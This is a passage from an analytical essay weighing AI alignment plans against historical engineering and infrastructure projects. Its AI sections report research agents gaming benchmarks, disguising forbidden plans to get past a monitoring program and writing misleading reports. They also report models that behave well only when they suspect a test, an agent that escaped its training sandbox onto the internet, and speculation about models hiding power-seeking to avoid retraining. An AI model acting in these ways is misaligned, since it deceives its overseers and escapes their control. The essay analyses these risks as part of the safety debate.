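The middle column comes from benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to larger models, including one for deception that was 4.5 times the size of the original. In automated audits, which the agents had not trained against, the new models behaved better in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behavior and did not merely learn the tests.

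The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could test and revise their methods, while the people submitted ideas without ever seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison.

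Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, and the second averages all the ideas from six researchers. In Anthropic's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents' method did only 20 per cent better. The agents' lower cost may matter more than the quality of their methods, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

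In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Existing research seems to have helped more. On sycophancy, agents closed 29 per cent of the gap when they began with a literature survey and 21 per cent when they didn't, though this compares single runs. The agents mostly stayed close to published work, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used one known technique.

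The training had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but a drop on all ten models probably isn't, even given that several of the tests started from the same model. Fixing reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

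A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

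Their last experiment most closely resembles the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, with full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

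This is impressive, but the same audit was both the target and the test, whereas the main experiments used an independent audit. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index, so the result provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would last through heavy training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

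In Carlsmith's terms, both studies gave the agents a number to improve. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark yet, either because they are new or because they were too mild to measure in weaker models. Others might appear only after days of work, so each experiment would be slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback comes faster.

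### Evidence against the plan

AI agents did much worse in a test by Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of post-training. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the models' methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

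On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15 per cent. The improvement also seems to have come from older methods that Sol could look up. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, scored better but still didn't fully solve the task.

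Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, then wrote misleading reports. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully. This is a problem for the 2022 plan, which depended on research being much easier to check than to do.

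The agents in Epoch's test also had a number to improve, so measurability can't explain why they did so much worse than Anthropic's. The gap is more likely because Anthropic's agents could succeed by refining published methods on small models with obvious faults, while Epoch's had to come up with something new. If so, current agents could speed up the parts of alignment research where people already know roughly what to do.

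Epoch tested only one invention, though, and results like this date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a broader conclusion in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A second doubt is whether alignment training generalizes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The August study's results on hidden benchmarks suggest otherwise, but those benchmarks tested the same ten failures in new settings, which requires only fairly limited generalization.

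The tests may also be losing their value as models learn to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 10 per cent of the remaining 4 per cent, or 0.4 per cent of all tests, and evaluators will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 25.

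There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 does this. A model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Leike thought evaluation awareness had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results in 2025. When his colleagues removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. But Opus 4.5 is an earlier model, and if a model nearly always suspects a test, the results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

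### Pauses, safety cases and a six-week delay

The companies can stop training a model at any time, and in 2026 two of them did so briefly. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause, the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking.

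In September another OpenAI agent got onto the internet from the isolated environment where it was training. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system OpenAI has since built that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a great improvement, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, because isolation alone had failed to contain the models.

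OpenAI also wants to require a written safety argument before it continues any advanced training that relies on trial and error. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power call a rigorous version of this a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make rigorous because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted, so for now OpenAI trains its models without the kind of evidence it thinks it should have.

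On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The stated reason, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no accident preceded the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it for research on making models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

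Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model how quickly AI could automate its own development. They estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though they suspect this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining waits.

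The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. In the forecasters' model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures measure only how much later dangerous systems would arrive, and exclude whatever Anthropic learns about alignment in the meantime, which was part of the reason for the wait.

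This reflects a larger disagreement about how much time alignment needs. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposes a law that would make every company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

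OpenAI's leaders have also called for common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. They want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. They have not said where the first threshold should be or what a company must do to pass.

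## What large samples of projects show

Estimating how often it works to start a project before solving its hardest part requires large samples of projects chosen without regard to outcome, which famous projects can't provide. Existing samples mostly cover dams, roads, railways and weapons.

### The Hiding Hand

The Karnaphuli paper mill opened in 1953 in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. One kind of bamboo from the nearby hills supplied about 85 per cent of its raw material. This bamboo flowers only once in 50 to 70 years and then dies, and it did so in the mill's seventh year. The dead stems fell apart on their way down the river, and new shoots needed several years to grow. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber and began testing faster-growing plants.

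The economist Albert Hirschman (1967) built a general argument on this story in *The principle of the hiding hand*. He argued that the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble, because they would not have trusted themselves to find a way out. People underestimate difficulties, but also their own ingenuity, since "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us". The two errors roughly cancel out, so people attempt things they can do but would not otherwise have dared to try. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand.

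Hirschman also thought it better for the difficulties to appear late. By then people have spent money and staked their reputations, so they try harder. He compared two colonial projects in East Africa that met similar financial trouble. The authorities abandoned a groundnut-farming scheme after a few years. The managers of the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, who already had a dam, ran power lines to Kenya and found new customers. Hirschman admitted that this kind of persistence can also lead people to waste more money on a failing project.

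His argument supports deferred-solution bets less than it seems to. The mill's planners did not know they had a problem, whereas people who make a deferred-solution bet know the problem is unsolved and are already counting on their ingenuity to solve it. They therefore have less ingenuity to draw on beyond what they have already assumed.

### Two thousand projects

Hirschman based his principle on 11 projects financed by the World Bank, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. Bent Flyvbjerg's 2016 paper *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* tested the principle on 2,062 projects from 104 countries. Flyvbjerg studies large projects at Oxford, and he and his colleagues had spent 20 years collecting the data.

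For each project, he divided the actual construction cost, adjusted for inflation, by the estimate at the time of the decision to build. He did the same for benefits, which he measured by use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or power from a dam. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do.

The last column below comes from a companion paper, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein 2015), and covers the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits.

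| Project type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual use ÷ estimate | Share where benefits beat estimates by more than costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0% (of 4) |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
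| All | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, then, projects cost 39 per cent more than planned and attracted 10 per cent less use. Suppose a project promised benefits worth 1.5 times its cost. With average errors it would deliver

1.5 × 0.90 / 1.39 ≈ 0.97

or slightly less than it cost.

Some projects did fit Hirschman's pattern. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent higher than forecast. The 22 per cent is a crude count, however, because it includes projects that came in under budget and delivered the forecast benefits, where nothing needed rescuing. The other 78 per cent also includes any project that met both estimates exactly, so being in that group doesn't mean that something went wrong.

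Hirschman had also expected planners to learn from such experiences and judge risks better. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, though overruns fell by about half a per cent a year among the 327 with fuller data.

### Did Flyvbjerg test a straw man?

Lavagnon Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man. Hirschman had devised the Hiding Hand partly as an argument against cost-benefit analysis, and Flyvbjerg had used cost-benefit figures to reject it. Ika also objected that first-year figures leave out unintended effects, benefits over a project's whole life, and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about.

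Ika looked instead at 161 World Bank projects. He counted a project as a case of the Hiding Hand if its management had gone badly but the project had succeeded. About 13 per cent fit this description. Only 3 per cent were both badly managed and unsuccessful, the pattern Flyvbjerg had called typical.

Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika's data were opinions. Ika had asked project supervisors to remember a project they knew and rate it from 1 to 7, and people tend to remember their work favourably. Flyvbjerg also objected that Ika had counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would produce more successes. This second objection is correct but explains only part of the result. Random answers would put 24 per cent of projects in Hirschman's group (3/7 × 4/7) and 18 per cent in the other (3/7 × 3/7), a ratio of 4 to 3. Ika found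 about 4 to 1, so favourable memories are probably the bigger problem.

Flyvbjerg answered the straw man charge by pointing out that difficulties appear in his data as higher costs or lower use, and clever solutions as lower costs or higher use. He also cited a review of transport projects in which wider economic effects, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. Adding 20 per cent to the average of 0.90 for benefits gives 1.08, still well below the 1.39 for costs.

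Even so, the charge is partly fair. Flyvbjerg relies on a line in Hirschman's book that people "typically" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are. That line is about why people start. Hirschman is vaguer in his essay about what happens next, writing that people stuck with unexpected difficulties "sometimes even succeed". But he also presented the idea as a possible general principle of action, and politicians find it convenient. When a San Francisco transit terminal went about $300 million over budget, former mayor Willie Brown wrote that if people knew the real cost from the start, "nothing would ever be approved".

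In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) addressed one of Ika's objections by estimating benefits over 40 years of operation. They valued each dam's electricity at the cost of generating the same amount from fossil fuels. Of 43 projects, 18 stayed close to budget and were worth building. Another 14 (33 per cent) went well over budget but were still worth building, and Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit these to the Hiding Hand. Nine (21 per cent) went over budget and were not worth building, and neither were two that kept to budget.

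This is an easier test than Flyvbjerg's, because an expensive dam can pass even if its benefits were no greater than forecast. According to the study's tables, benefits exceeded their estimates by more than costs did in only seven of the 14 dams, and those seven make up 16 per cent of the whole sample. Including nine dams that stayed near budget and exceeded their benefit forecasts, as Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would, raises the share to 37 per cent, about twice their figure for dams. Some of that could be luck, since a dam's electricity counts as more valuable by this measure whenever fuel prices rise.

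The study also compares an average benefit overrun of 89 per cent with an average cost overrun of 52 per cent. Each average covers only the projects that overran, so the comparison selects on the outcome.

Hirschman's pattern therefore appears in 13, 22 or 33 per cent of projects, depending on who counts and how. Even Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins accept that it isn't typical. Ingenuity rescues some troubled projects, but planners would be unwise to rely on it.

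### Weapons with immature technology

New weapons often depend on an invention, which roads and dams rarely do. GAO has compared programmes that began development with mature technologies to those that did not. It judges maturity by the technology readiness scale, which doesn't measure how hard the remaining steps are. A part at level 3 (a proof of concept) may be a year from working or may never work.

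GAO published one comparison in March 2006 and another, covering more programmes, in *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). The percentages are average growth in research and development costs since the first full estimate.

| Report | Programmes reviewed | Began with mature technologies | Began with immature technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 52 | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| March 2007 | 62 | 2.6% | 32.3% |

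Immature technology may not explain all of this large gap. The Pentagon probably uses the newest technology in its most ambitious weapons, which might overrun anyway. GAO chose programmes by cost, stage and congressional interest, not at random. Only 16 per cent had fully mature technologies at the start, or about ten programmes if that share applies to all 62, so one or two well-run programmes could pull that group's average down. The two reports are also not independent, since many of the same programmes probably appear in both.

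Flyvbjerg's figures are another reason for caution. The projects he studied went over budget by 39 per cent on average, though most used familiar methods. He measured costs differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but projects can clearly exceed their budgets without any new technology.

Individual programmes do fit GAO's explanation. The 2005 edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* contrasts the F/A-22 fighter with the JASSM missile. The fighter's technology and design matured late, which contributed to large cost increases and delays. The missile's managers knew much more at each critical stage, and the missile had few such problems. But programmes can identify their technologies as mature and still have significant delays and overruns, as six of the eight weapon programmes in one sample did.

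GAO compares programmes by maturity on cost, but its figures on delay combine the two groups. *Assessments of Selected Programs 2008* (2008) reports an average delay of 21 months across the Pentagon's whole portfolio of 95 major programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) found that only 21 per cent of the 2008 portfolio was stable and on track with its original cost and schedule.

Nearly two decades later, the Pentagon still often starts programmes before their technologies are mature. In 2026 GAO reported that almost half the programmes on a fast-track route had entered it with immature technologies. The route is meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that seven of eight current fast-track projects were immature. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle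 with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and that the department agreed.

### When every part has to work

Risk grows quickly when a project has many immature parts, and averages don't show this. In an extreme example, 42 of the 44 critical elements of the Army's Future Combat Systems were still immature halfway through its schedule.

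Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 42 had a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would be ready is

0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12

or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is still only 66 per cent.

This is too pessimistic in one way, because managers can drop a part or accept a weaker version. The parts also would not be independent, because a good year for the budget or the engineering staff helps many of them at once and makes it more likely that all succeed together. But when programmes depend on each other, overruns and delays in one can also spread to the rest of the network, as GAO warned in 2007.

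### How much do parallel routes help?

With parallel routes, only one attempt has to succeed. If *n* independent routes each have a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

On these assumptions, a second independent route for each of Future Combat Systems' 42 immature parts would have raised the chance of all 42 being ready from 12 to 90 per cent. With two routes at 95 per cent each, a single part would have had a 99.75 per cent chance of being ready. The Army would have had to pay for 42 more development efforts.

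Independence is a strong assumption, though. All the routes may need the same scarce material, or rely on the same mistaken theory. In the wartime bomb project, every route was in trouble at once in the summer of 1944. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause defeats every route, and *q* the chance that a given route works if this does not happen. The chance of at least one success is then

(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)

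If *c* is 50 per cent and *q* is 60 per cent, a single route has a 30 per cent chance, the same as an independent route with *p* = 0.3.

| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes with a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

Going from one route to five adds 53 percentage points to the chance of success if the routes are independent, but only 19 if they share this cause of failure. With the shared cause, no number of routes can raise the chance above 50 per cent. Halving the risk from that cause would help much more, raising the chance with three routes from 47 to 70 per cent. It therefore makes sense to look for routes that would fail for different reasons before adding more of the same kind. Nobody knows *c* in advance, though, and teams that share a mistaken theory are badly placed to estimate it.

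### What the samples leave out

None of these samples gives a success rate for projects that committed before solving a critical subproblem. Flyvbjerg's benefit figures for bridges depend on first-year traffic, so they exclude bridges that were never finished. The hydropower study covers only completed dams. Flyvbjerg thinks his data make projects in general look better than they are, because well-managed ones are more likely to keep and release their records.

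The samples also contain little information about whether anyone solved a hard problem. A 40 per cent overrun might have paid for a breakthrough or for extra concrete. If a team gives up on a critical part and lowers its goal, the project may even look cheaper. To measure the success rate, researchers would need to list projects when they commit, note which critical subproblems are unsolved, and follow every project to its end, including the cancelled ones. GAO's reports come closest because they record which technologies were immature at the start, but they mainly compare costs.

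The large samples contain almost no irretrievable failures. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins weigh losses of $2.3 billion on the nine bad dams against gains of $11.3 billion on the 14 that overran but were still worthwhile. This comparison makes sense for the World Bank, which finances many dams and can survive a bad one, but it is much less useful for judging a project whose failure would rule out another attempt. The worst outcome Flyvbjerg describes came from Nigeria's Bornu railway, one of the projects Hirschman had studied. Flyvbjerg writes that the railway catalysed the ethnic conflict that led to the Biafran civil war of 1967 to 1970, in which people starved. Figures for construction cost and first-year traffic would not include these harms.

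## What the cases share, and how alignment plans compare

Nobody has taken a large sample of projects that committed before solving a critical subproblem and followed each from commitment to outcome, so the best evidence comes from comparing a few closely. Three of the eight historical cases each include two such commitments with different outcomes, so the table below has eleven historical rows, followed by one for AI alignment.

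| Bet | Gap at commitment | Evidence that it was solvable | Routes | Representative test | Could it wait? | Could people retry? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's Aerodrome | Control in flight | Stable unpiloted models | One | None before launch | Until the money ran out | Once | Unsolved, programme ended |
| Wrights' engine and propellers | Light engine, efficient propellers | Other builders' motors, a guess about ships | One | Yes, for the engine | Yes | Yes | Solved in time |
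| Manhattan Project | Barrier, plutonium bomb design | Sound theory, tiny samples | Several | For the implosion bomb | No | Yes, at great cost | Too late for the war with Germany, in time for the one with Japan |
| Nuclear aircraft | Hot, light, shielded reactor | Experts thought it probably achievable | Two | None at flight weight | Yes | Yes | Unsolved, programme ended |
| Apollo's F-1 engine | Stable combustion | Cure in a smaller engine | One engine, many injectors | Yes, full-size firings | Until the end of 1969 | Yes, on the ground | Solved in time |
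| Starship refuelling | Pumping cold propellant between ships | Transfers of ordinary propellant | Two landers, both needing it | Possible, not yet done | Yes, at a cost in prestige | Yes | Open |
| Emergency reactor cooling | Proof that it would work | Small laboratory experiments | One main system | Not until 1978 | Yes, but plants kept opening | Not after a large release | Shown to work late |
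| American nuclear waste | A permanent site | Studies of salt and rock | Several sites, mostly one at a time | Impossible over 100,000 years | Yes | Yes | Unsolved, reactors still running |
| Human genome | Price of sequencing | A record of improvement | Many | Yes, smaller genomes | Yes | Yes | Solved in time |
| National Ignition Facility | Ignition | Simulations, a smaller laser | One laser, several capsule designs | Only the facility itself | Yes | Yes | Solved ten years late |
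| Tritium breeding | A working blanket | Sound nuclear physics | Several blanket designs | Only in a fusion reactor | Yes | Yes, for money | Open |
| AI alignment | Aligning systems people can't check | Progress on weaker models | Many methods, one main plan | Doubtful | Only by losing ground to rivals | Disputed | Open |

Anyone who fills in such a table knows how the projects ended, and may call the evidence weak because a project failed. The last column also can't be used to estimate success rates, since most of these projects are famous. But the table can still provide evidence against an explanation, because one clear exception shows that a factor does not decide the outcome by itself.

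### Testing the explanations

Good evidence at the start did not guarantee success. The designers of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) had detailed simulations and results from an earlier laser but were ten years late, while the Wrights started with only a guess about propellers and solved the problem in one winter.

How far a project extrapolated beyond its evidence seems to matter more. NIF had several dozen times the energy of the laser before it, and Langley's large machine weighed 28 times as much as his model. NIF's simulations predicted far too much energy even after scientists adjusted them to fit earlier shots. A model can fit every past experiment and still fail at the next scale if a previously minor effect becomes important. The error can also be harmless, as in the first LOFT reactor test, where the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. Hanford's B Reactor is the main exception.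 It had 250 times the design power of its predecessor but succeeded because it had spare fuel channels.

Trying several approaches at once helped the Manhattan Project, whose three enrichment plants ended up supplying partly enriched uranium to one another. It did not save the nuclear aircraft, because the two engine designs carried heat differently but both needed a very hot reactor light enough to fly with its shield. The genome project funded many new ways to read DNA but finished with an improved version of the oldest method. NASA had no substitute for the F-1 engine, though its engineers tried 14 injector patterns inside it.

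AI companies also use several alignment methods, but their main plan relies on AI systems to do alignment research. These systems may all make the same mistakes, so adding more copies would not help much.

Competing companies also differ from the bomb project's parallel routes, only one of which had to work. If three companies each build a system that could cause a catastrophe, all three systems may have to be safe. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of building a safe system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent, but the chance that all three succeed is only 73 per cent. An aligned system might protect people from a misaligned one, which would improve the odds, but nobody has shown that this would work.

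Access to representative tests matches the projects' outcomes best. The teams behind the Wrights' engine, the F-1 and the genome project could all fail such tests and try again, and all three succeeded in time. Langley had no such test, NIF's scientists had to build the whole facility first, and regulators relied on emergency cooling for more than a decade before anyone tried it on a nuclear core. The Manhattan Project is a partial exception, since the Army built K-25 without a pilot plant and dropped the uranium bomb without a full test. Testing may also matter less than this pattern suggests, because easy problems are often easy to test.

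Being able to wait did little by itself. The United States has been waiting for a nuclear waste site since the 1950s, and missiles took over the nuclear aircraft's job while its designers were still working. Waiting helped NIF because a failed shot destroyed only a capsule, so its scientists could keep changing the capsule and firing again. Most of the other successful projects also failed repeatedly before they succeeded.

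### Machines that run without the missing part

Most of the gaps in the table were performance gaps, meaning that the machine could not do its job until someone filled them. Managers therefore could not ignore them. K-25 could not enrich uranium without a barrier, and an F-1 engine with unstable combustion burned up on the test stand.

Emergency cooling and waste disposal were safety gaps. The reactors sold electricity without a proven answer to either, so nothing forced a solution.

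The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees the same weakness in AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they would not be forced to solve it "until it's too late".

That is only partly true, because part of alignment is a performance gap. Customers don't want a programming assistant that ignores instructions or fakes its test results, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults. But customers can't complain about faults they never see, such as a model behaving well only while people can check its work. The nuclear cases suggest that companies will spend more readily on visible faults.

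A law can make an unsolved safety problem hold up a project, as an unsolved performance problem would. Sweden's 1977 law made new reactors wait for a waste plan, and the country now has an approved waste site. California's similar rule has lasted 50 years without producing a site, probably because a single state could not make the federal government build one. A rule that stopped AI companies from training more capable models until they had shown that their safeguards worked would follow Sweden's approach, but it would need to cover all the main competitors.

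### Yudkowsky's three examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks one feature of alignment matters more than any of these. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that people will get only one real attempt at aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a sufficiently bad failure would kill everyone. The essay uses three historical examples, none about AI.

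NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update to help the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

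AI companies likewise plan to correct a misaligned model by retraining it or shutting it down, which works only while they still control it. Yudkowsky argues that being able to make repairs offsets the underlying difficulty without removing it, just as wings hold up an aeroplane without making it weightless.

In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, after 330 days in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA understood the physics and had tested its equipment on the ground, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

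The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners had learned from the First World War. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly and France fell. Although the French army could learn from each of the many battles it had fought, it could not fight the whole war again.

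All three examples are failures, so they can't show how often projects with only one chance succeed. NASA landed both Viking spacecraft on Mars at the first attempt. Some readers of the essay pointed out that the Germans had only one chance in 1940 and succeeded. Having only one chance makes failure more serious, but it doesn't mean that failure is likely.

Carlsmith had made a similar point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would get no second chance if it contained a deadly poison, but people rarely worry about this because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also got difficult things right the first time, including the Moon landing, by learning enough from safer attempts beforehand.

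Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to expect failure, which is that nobody understands AI well enough. NASA could predict from known physics that a probe ought to work. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but no theory to predict which new ones would. He adds that good engineers refuse projects too far beyond their understanding. An aerospace engineer, for example, would not try to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, however carefully they worked.

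I think the comparison with alchemy is unfair to current research, because researchers can measure and fix a fair number of specific faults. But the F-1 supports the underlying point. Its engineers could succeed without a predictive theory because they could wreck engines and keep testing.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that human science could overcome every alignment difficulty he lists if it had 100 years and unlimited attempts. He gives an example from AI. Most neural networks used a complicated function that passed training signals badly through many layers, and it took researchers decades to find and widely adopt a much simpler function that works better. Alignment may have simple answers too, but people might not have them in time.

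### How much carries over?

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he thinks they can learn a great deal before then. Researchers can build small examples of alignment failures, study deception in models too weak to get away with it, and test ways of reading what happens inside a model. He also expects developers to keep training models as the models gradually become more capable, so alignment would not have to survive one enormous jump in capability. He therefore thinks the lack of second chances makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

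Yudkowsky replies that he never denied people can learn from weaker AI, but he doubts they can learn enough. He argues that any method for surviving a system that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on systems that couldn't, and the results may not carry over, just as someone who can be trusted with ten dollars may still steal a billion because the temptation is greater.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks describes the disagreement as quantitative. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects that work with weaker systems can substantially change the odds. He thinks Yudkowsky accounts for this poorly in his writing.

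A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance if nobody prepares, and that preparation would remove nine-tenths of the risk if every lesson carried over. If a share *k* of the benefit carries over, then

remaining risk = 60% × (1 − 0.9 × *k*)

The risk is 6 per cent if everything carries over, 33 per cent if half does, and 55 per cent if only a tenth does. Nobody has measured *k* for superintelligence, so both sides could accept the formula and still disagree completely about what to do.

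The historical cases give no typical value for *k*. The small LOFT reactor was apparently a good guide to large reactors, while the earlier Semiscale rig was too unlike them to settle anything. NIF's predecessor gave false confidence. The Wrights learned most of what they needed from gliders but discovered one dangerous control problem only when they began flying in circles.

In the August 2026 experiments by Anthropic's researchers, the alignment gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This supports Marks and Christiano's position, but the researchers knew which faults they were fixing and could check the results.

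Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the hard parts of alignment have yet to appear. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he explains that people could still understand what models did by reading a record of it, and that the misaligned models researchers had found were easy to catch because they often wrote down their bad intentions. He was still most worried about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because gaining money and influence helps with nearly all of them. A model that learned to seek power in this way might hide it to avoid being retrained. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 per cent.

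### Can people avoid a critical try?

Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try. He defines the first critical try as the point when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the systems want, because people can no longer stop them.

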